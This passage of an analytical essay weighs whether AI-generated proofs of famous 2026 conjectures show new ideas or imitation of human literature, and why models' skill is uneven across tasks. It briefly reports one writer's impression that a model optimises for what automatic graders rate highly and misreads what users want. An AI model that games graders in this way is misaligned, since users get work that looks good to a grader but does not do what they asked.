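Suppose the frequency doubles at each stage. If the force added at stage $k$ shrinks like $2^{-10k}$, the sum becomes infinite from the tenth derivative on, but if it shrinks like $2^{-k^2}$, the sum is finite for every derivative. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved a smooth force for one simpler equation, but for similar equations the force had only a limited number of derivatives. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, found a variant that gave a smooth force for two more equations, and Tao thought it very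 likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's model reached the result first, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result "not without controversy". Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent a year on the problem and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the model. If the model did learn from the drafts, it had human work much closer to its proof than the published literature was. Even if it didn't, the published strategy was available to it.

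Alpöge and Buckmaster's later proof, for the case with no outside force, also followed a route that experts knew. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026) describes this method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and calls it one of the expected paths to the result.

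OpenAI's 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, another of the October results, surprised experts much more. For over a century, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip around Riemann's line. The proof rules out all zeros in the strip with a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip. It follows that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x=10^{40}$ that is about $10^{35}$, while the full Riemann hypothesis gives about $10^{20}$. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

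The ideas in the proof are less surprising than the result. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering numbers by their factors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues sum up its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. So a result that seems impossible to specialists can still come from combining methods they already had.

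The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks more original. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the AI-written paper the night it came out and sent her reactions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that she said the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, unlike the codes researchers had been using. But she thought a proof with a more natural, existing code might be possible, and complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied.

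This last problem makes originality hard to judge in general. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that a mathematician's first duty on proving a theorem is to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI's papers don't attribute ideas properly. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) started *oai-math-revised*, a community project to improve the papers, including their incomplete citations. Until specialists have gone through the proofs, a step that looks new may come from an obscure paper that the model learned from but didn't cite.

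### The dispute over new concepts

Thane Ruthenis argued in September 2026 that AI-generated mathematics had so far been "conceptually stale", including the Navier–Stokes result. Ruthenis thought the models had produced counterexamples and other laborious constructions by assembling known pieces in predictable ways, and that nothing they had done compared with move 37, an AlphaGo move that human players had not expected. Ruthenis expected models capable of new insights to produce small ones before enormous results, and took the reverse order as a sign that something was missing. Even a random proof generator could prove anything eventually, so a method that improves with more computation may still be unable to reach every kind of idea in a practical amount of time.

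Byrnes largely agreed, and offered a way to recognise new concepts. When mathematicians enter an unfamiliar field, they spend weeks or months confused before they gain new ways of thinking about it, and the best human work puts everyone else through the same process. Byrnes thought AI results did not, because experts with the right background could understand them at once. The results gave these experts new information but did not require a new way of thinking.

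Both wrote before the October and November results, when most of the well-known AI results were disproofs, so the description of AI results as counterexamples and constructions is now out of date. VP ≠ VNP, for example, means that no efficient method of a certain kind exists, and no number of examples could prove that. But the share of counterexamples doesn't show whether the ideas are new, because a general proof can be a routine combination of known theorems, and a counterexample can need a completely new kind of object.

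Byrnes's test has had mixed results since then. The best evidence in its favour comes from Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros in an especially troublesome place. OpenAI's October release included a proof that they don't exist. Mathematicians soon posted simpler and simpler versions, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages with more elementary, classical tools. Experts evidently didn't need a new language to understand it. Similarly, Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler refutations of the exponential time hypothesis within days.

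However, Andrew Granville and other number theorists had spent decades trying to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. If a three-page proof from classical tools was possible all along, the model found something that many experts had looked for and missed. A system that knows a great deal of mathematics and searches it very effectively would be expected to do this, but it would be odd to dismiss the result as stale. The speed of the simplification is also a less reliable sign of staleness than it was when only people simplified proofs. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed no human originality for it, and Barreto also used AI.

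Nobody can yet apply Byrnes's test to the Riemann proof, because nobody has understood it. Tao's first impression is that it uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, a large network of connections between number theory and other fields. The proof could be long because it contains a new idea that takes years to absorb or because it has an enormous number of routine steps. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objected that the point of mathematics is to answer the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't.

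Aaronson disagrees on novelty and sees "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October results, although hardly anyone had understood the proofs at the time. One result solved a problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected. Another broke a speed barrier for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that had stood since the 1960s. Results like these are hard to explain with a simple version of imitation. A model that only copied experts' opinions would have predicted the wrong answer to the 2007 problem, just as it would repeat astronomers' mistakes about Venus, but a model that used the experts' methods could still have reached the right one.

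Human mathematics also reuses known ideas, which is the strongest reason to doubt that "stale" results are a sign of mere copying. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians commonly have only a few tricks that they apply again and again. Sauer's own trick replaces a smooth space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The trick was already published, but even Sauer had not seen that it would solve those problems.

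Nearly all working mathematicians would fall short if their work were compared with the greatest human ideas of two centuries. A fair version of the novelty argument would therefore compare a few months of AI proofs with ordinary human ones. Specialists could read proofs of similar importance, rewritten in the same style to hide who wrote them, and judge which contain a new concept. If a much larger share of the human proofs did, Ruthenis and Byrnes would have good evidence for a real difference.

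Some of the results also seem to build on one another. OpenAI's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a computer can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release. The model's proof avoids a step in the usual plan, which was to describe the whole numbers inside the fractions in a particular way that nobody could find. Four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann result. That is only a step or two, far fewer than people took to get from counting to the Langlands programme. But Byrnes worried that errors would pile up in models sealed in a box, and a proof checker largely removes that danger in mathematics.

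### Dividing the credit

Most of the ideas that experts have so far recognised in these results came from the human literature. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, these models used sieves, codes, fluid constructions and the Langlands programme, all of which people had developed. Wilton considers it unjust that companies profit from models that learned to reason by copying mathematicians' freely available work. In making this complaint, Wilton assumes that the origin claim is largely true.

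The contribution of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Formal mathematics suits RLVR unusually well, because a proof checker gives a very reliable reward. But outsiders don't have access to the base models, so they can't test whether a base model would ever solve these problems with the same time and tools. The October release also includes little information about the process, since only ten proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

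A proof checker is also valuable after training. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one line out of 10,000, which would be extraordinarily careful work. In a proof of 17 million lines, it would make about 1,700 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be

$$0.9999^{17{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{-738}$$

The model can use Lean to find each faulty line, then rewrite it. Proofs of this length are therefore practically impossible without a checker, no matter how much mathematics a model has learned.

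More is public about inference compute and teams of agents. The ten results that OpenAI published in August took about \$2,000 worth of tokens in total to find, according to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Navier–Stokes, by contrast, took 10,000 agents, which worked for about 100 years in total if they all ran for the full 88 hours. The quasi-Riemann proof also didn't come from the standard procedure, so the average cost is a poor guide to the hardest problems. Most of the other results didn't need a team of agents, so the explanation for them has to be the model's training and a few hours of reasoning.

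As well as writing the literature, people chose the problems and in some cases steered the work. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more compute, but he thought both must have contributed.

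Calegari also borrows Litt's analogy of the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. In this analogy, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf. Calegari later agreed with a critic that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. The analogy still captures what is impressive about the result, because the library has vastly more worthless books than proofs. Finding the right one takes an excellent sense of where to look, which a model could have learned from human mathematics, from reinforcement learning or from both. Calegari concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin", meaning the work of understanding it.

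Tao also treats solving problems as only a stand-in for the real aim of understanding. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) criticises an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically. This view is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't imply that the models merely copied, since a model could discover a proof that nobody had imagined and still explain it badly.

### Rich data and checkable answers

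These results contradict any useful version of the narrow coverage claim, because the solutions were not in the data. The problems may have needed methods similar to those used on solved problems, but specialists had failed to see the similarity, sometimes for decades, so nobody could have used it to predict these successes. The broader idea that models do best where people have written down many useful methods is still quite plausible.

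Mathematics is a poor place to test that broader idea against its main rival, reinforcement learning, because it has both an enormous literature to imitate and answers that a computer can check. Models could succeed there because imitation gave them the methods, because reinforcement learning taught them to find proofs, or because one would not have worked without the other.

The October release offers weak evidence for the coverage claim. By Leech and colleagues' count, it includes results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important. If OpenAI's model tried all 500, it got results on 18% of them, compared with 8% of the remaining 3,500. The coverage claim would predict this difference, since important problems usually have more literature. But OpenAI may have spent more compute on famous problems, and famous problems may differ in other ways.

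Anthropic and OpenAI also reached some of the same results at nearly the same time. Both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. If their models learned from much the same literature, they might become able to solve the same problems at about the same time. But the companies also use similar training methods, and news of one company's success may have prompted the other to publish.

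A better experiment would keep the proof checker and vary the training data. A developer could remove one branch of mathematics from the training text, let the model practise in that branch with Lean, and see whether it could work out the missing ideas. One reader of Ruthenis's argument proposed a related test, which would train a model on everything except general relativity, give it a single textbook on the subject, and then assign it research tasks that a competent graduate student could do. If a model did well without the literature, that would be strong evidence that it can discover ideas without having seen them before. If it failed only in the removed branch, the origin claim would look much stronger, even if the model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

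## Why models are strong at some work and weak at other work

Mathematics has a large literature to imitate and an automatic way to check results. Most other work lacks one or both, and models' results vary a great deal. In the same year that models settled famous conjectures, researchers tested models on guessing which of two research proposals experts would prefer, and all but one did no better than chance. If imitation explains what models can do, it should also help explain such gaps.

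### One ranking for most tasks

Benchmark scores at first suggest that skill is hardly uneven. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 base models on eight benchmarks, from common sense to programming. A single dimension, roughly a weighted average of the eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Three dimensions accounted for about 97%.

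Later models show much the same pattern. Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject predicts its rank in another fairly well. Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations are too high because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The correlations may be lower among models released in the same month.

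High correlations are compatible with very uneven skill. Suppose the score of model $m$ on benchmark $i$ is

$$B_{i,m} = b_i + \gamma_i\, g_m + e_{i,m}$$

where $g_m$ is the model's general level, $\gamma_i$ is how strongly the benchmark responds to it, $b_i$ is the score of a model whose general level is zero, and $e_{i,m}$ is whatever remains. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 20, 25 and 30 on another, the rankings agree perfectly, yet every model is far weaker on the second test. Correlations describe how models compare with one another. They say nothing about $b_i$, which is where most of the unevenness could be.

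One common explanation for the correlations is that models have a general ability that they apply to everything. Another, which the lookup-table theory favours, is that companies train on similar data, so the same tasks are familiar to all their models. Ruan and colleagues have some evidence for each. Within a family of models of different sizes, such as Llama 2, the general dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Differences in data can't easily explain that rise, because a developer usually trains the members of a family on much the same text. But the third dimension mostly reflected programming, and the sample included models trained specially on code, so the choice of data probably had an effect too.

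Developers seem able to push one subject ahead of another, but these differences are small next to the general trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one dominant dimension in scores on 39 benchmarks and names the main remaining difference after Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models are better at software engineering than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level.

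### Uneven results at work

The differences between tasks are much larger in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the jobs that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

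| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the improvement may not be purely a gain in ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported in September that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, though they may keep that work for themselves for reasons other than the agents' skill.

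Models' scores in science are similarly uneven. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions and 25% on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The first release of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, has 70 tasks that scientists took from their own work. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of them, the most of any model tested.

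In one test of judgement, even the best model did little better than guessing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a Claude model. The researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was much better than the other. Colleagues who had not taken part in the discussion agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

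A program that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so only Fable 5 showed any sign of skill. It reached 60% only when it reasoned at length, and scored 48% at its lowest setting. Claude Opus 5's results were indistinguishable from guessing, even though it was the best model on Terminal-Bench-Science. This is an exception, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others.

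The human standard is less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly more than chance, and Baig and colleagues then selected the clearest cases. The models could not discuss their choices. They also had specific faults, such as giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Part of their failure therefore came from misreading what the judges wanted.

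### Too little data

According to the imitation explanation, models are weak where human examples are scarce. The essay that describes models as having mostly crystallized intelligence places crystallized and fluid intelligence at two ends of a scale, which runs from shallow rules of thumb to the ability to tackle any new problem. It forecasts that if models are mostly near the crystallized end and general text runs short, developers will have to produce data one field at a time.

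Progress should then be fast in programming, mathematics and computer games, where a program can generate or grade endless examples, and in jobs where commercial use leaves a record. It should be slow in medicine, where each new piece of data may require an expensive experiment. The author gives only about a 20% chance that this seriously slows AI down, and mentions some evidence against it. For instance, models have become much better at chess since 2023, even though the number of chess games in their basic training data probably hasn't changed much.

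In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and teacher, writes that training on the public web easily gave models a broad range of knowledge, and that progress then got harder. To improve a model in some niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, clean it and reword it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. People generalise to a wider range of tasks from far less data. Ng still expects this piecemeal work, along with some generalisation, to keep progress rapid.

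Driving illustrates how much more practice AI systems use than people do. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, says its writer needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence. Waymo's system, which isn't a language model, has driven over 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, since a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move.

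Ng's account explains why models can be strong at some work and weak at other work, even if they do more than copy. But neither this account nor the companies' spending on expert data shows how badly models generalise.

### No automatic check

A second explanation is that models are weak at work whose quality a program can't check. RLVR needs a reward for each attempt, and an essay, a business plan or a choice of research topic has no automatic reward. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. These are their first results, and they plan to repeat the test with better models and harnesses.

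On this view, a model should have the faults that come from learning to please a grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's impression, based partly on other users' reactions, but it fits a model that has practiced extensively against automatic graders.

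The lack of an automatic check can't be enough to make models weak at a task, though. Translation has no automatic check comparable to a proof checker, and models learned to translate from text alone. Summarization has none either, and years ago people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to summaries written by humans. Examples of both tasks are abundant. So imitation can make up for a missing check where people have written down enough good work. The missing check is a more convincing explanation of weakness at skills that go beyond what the text contains.

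"Unverifiable" also covers two different problems. One is that a right answer exists but takes a long time to find out, as when a drug trial takes five years. The other is that experts don't agree on what good work is, as the researchers in TASTE mostly didn't before they discussed it. Better simulations might solve the first problem but wouldn't help with the second.

### Long tasks

A task that takes a week has more places to go wrong than one that takes an hour. If each of $n$ steps fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of success is

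$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each step, it completes a ten-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 13% of the time.

| Chance of failure per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to missing skills. If one step in fifty needs something the model never learned, a ten-step task has an 82% chance of containing no such step, and a 100-step task has a 13% chance. A second try often fixes a slip but never fixes a gap in knowledge, so the two need different remedies. There is also little data on long tasks, since people publish finished programs and papers but rarely a full record of the months of work behind them. Task length mostly makes other weaknesses worse, so it is only partly an alternative to the other explanations.

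OpenAI's figures fit the simple formula only loosely. Agents completed 46% of tasks that last around three hours, so the formula predicts that they would complete about $0.46^2$, or 21%, of tasks twice as long. They completed 35%. Agents can notice a mistake and go back, which the formula doesn't account for, and researchers may hand over only the long tasks that suit an agent.

If length also explains the difference between kinds of work, writing the serving code would have to take roughly six times as many steps as monitoring a training run, since $0.79^6$ is about 0.24. A difference that large is possible, but TASTE is clearer evidence against this explanation, because the models did badly even though they read only two short proposals and wrote at most a few thousand tokens.

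### Learning on the job

A model's weights don't change as it works, so it doesn't improve with experience on a job the way a person does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is the main reason models are less useful than one would expect from their test scores (*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, 2025). Companies pay to train models in advance to use browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on their own, and that if they aren't, AI that can do everything a person can isn't close.

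Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel answers that the biologist's job involves a hundred such small judgements, which depend on how one laboratory prepares its slides and change from day to day, and that nobody will build a training pipeline for each one.

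One objection is that it's cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy of a model learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is particular to one company. That seems right for many jobs. The objection still weakens the first half of the dilemma, because an AI company might sensibly train its models in advance even if they could learn on the job.

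Byrnes makes a more ambitious argument, that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating something that has it. Suppose a chess program plays ten million games against itself and changes its weights after each batch. The only practical way to find out how it will play at the end is to run the whole process. A language model imitating the program with fixed weights would have to work out the combined effect of those changes without making them. If it did make them, it would be running the program's learning algorithm rather than imitating the program. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to RLVR, and doubts that notes or a long context window can replace changes to the weights. Byrnes expects that a model given many connected concepts absent from its training data would fail to use them fluently.

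One reader asked why Byrnes wrote about language models in general when finished models have also had reinforcement learning. Byrnes conceded that the post had mixed several claims together. Researchers in a small field train networks on records of another program's learning, hoping the networks will then improve within a single prompt. Byrnes had read three papers from this field and thought the main idea didn't really work. Another reader pointed to a new system that seemed to progress the way human mathematicians do. Byrnes answered that it relied on Lean, a proof assistant, to check which proofs were right, whereas people did mathematics long before proof assistants existed.

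The argument is persuasive about exact imitation of a long learning process, but a worker rarely needs that. In ARC-AGI-3, the best models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games within one session and used fewer actions than the typical person who finished, so they evidently learn something on the job. Most jobs require learning more than the rules of a small game, which fit on a page of notes, but less than a new branch of science, which doesn't fit. The macrophage example may be one of the harder cases, because the biologist probably couldn't write down what makes the difference.

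### Cases that separate the explanations

Two tests of judgement in AI research allow a nearly fair comparison, because they draw on related literature and only one has a score.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's taste in choosing experiments. The model designs a series of machine learning experiments, a second agent writes the code for them, and the model decides what to try next. There are eight tasks, each with a budget of up to 120 hours. A model that reaches the best expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the expert's taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

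Models therefore beat experts on TasteVal, the long task with a score, and did about as well as guessing on TASTE, the short task without one. These results fit the explanation that models are weak at work that can't be checked, but not the explanation that they are weak at long tasks. However, the tests also differ in how much feedback the model gets. In TasteVal it sees the result of each experiment and can drop a bad idea, while in TASTE it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. The models' advantage on TasteVal may come from this feedback during the work, and not only from practice on checkable tasks in training.

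Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A program can't grade study design or choice of question with certainty, so the lack of an automatic check doesn't explain the difference. The data might, because the field's large literature describes methods in detail but contains very little about the questions researchers considered and dropped. The standard is also high, since most political scientists would presumably fail to pick better questions than a leading one.

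In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its concrete approaches far less well. This comparison measures resemblance rather than quality, since a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. The result still fits poorly with a strong version of the imitation explanation, because pretraining teaches models to predict what people will write next.

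Tasks where results can be checked but human examples are few are harder to find. The best case is the ARC-AGI-3 games, where models now do very well. This suggests that checking explains their strength better than human data does, unless the models had practised on many similar program-generated games.

Being able to check the work doesn't guarantee success either. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks the records for seven optimisation problems with clear scores, including file compression, the chess engine Stockfish and the speed of training a small language model. Language models contributed to two of the seven series, but none of the seven had clearly accelerated by August, unlike the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results. Some of these problems may have little room left for improvement. OpenAI's serving code is a similar puzzle, because programmers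 have published an enormous amount of code and can test much of what they write. Perhaps the agents lacked knowledge of the company's own systems, as Patel would expect, but the success rates alone can't establish that.

### What should improve next

If scarce data is the main problem, skills should improve one at a time as companies pay for examples of them, and the skills companies neglect should lag behind. Claude's progress in mathematics is consistent with this. The rapid gains in unfamiliar games are harder to explain this way.

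If models are weaker at open-ended work mainly because it lacks a check, the gap between checkable and open-ended work should keep widening until developers find a good substitute for one. So far 2026 fits this prediction fairly well. Models settled a series of conjectures, while every model tested on TASTE in August except Fable 5 scored about as well as guessing. Expert ratings or models that grade other models could provide a substitute, and judgement should then improve quickly. The evidence of a widening gap is weaker than it looks, because open-ended work is hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure even on technical work.

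If models do worse on long tasks because of their length, making fewer mistakes per step should raise success most, in relative terms, on the longest tasks. That happened at OpenAI, where the success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose 2.7-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. The two gains were almost equal in percentage points.

If Patel's explanation is right, models will keep disappointing in jobs that require a lot of local knowledge until they can learn as they work, however high their test scores. Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, significant progress by 2030, and human-level learning on the job only after another five to ten years. Patel also found it very implausible that models without this ability could work out how to build it. METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration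 at Anthropic. This makes it a little less implausible, since models with fixed weights are already speeding up the research that produces their successors.
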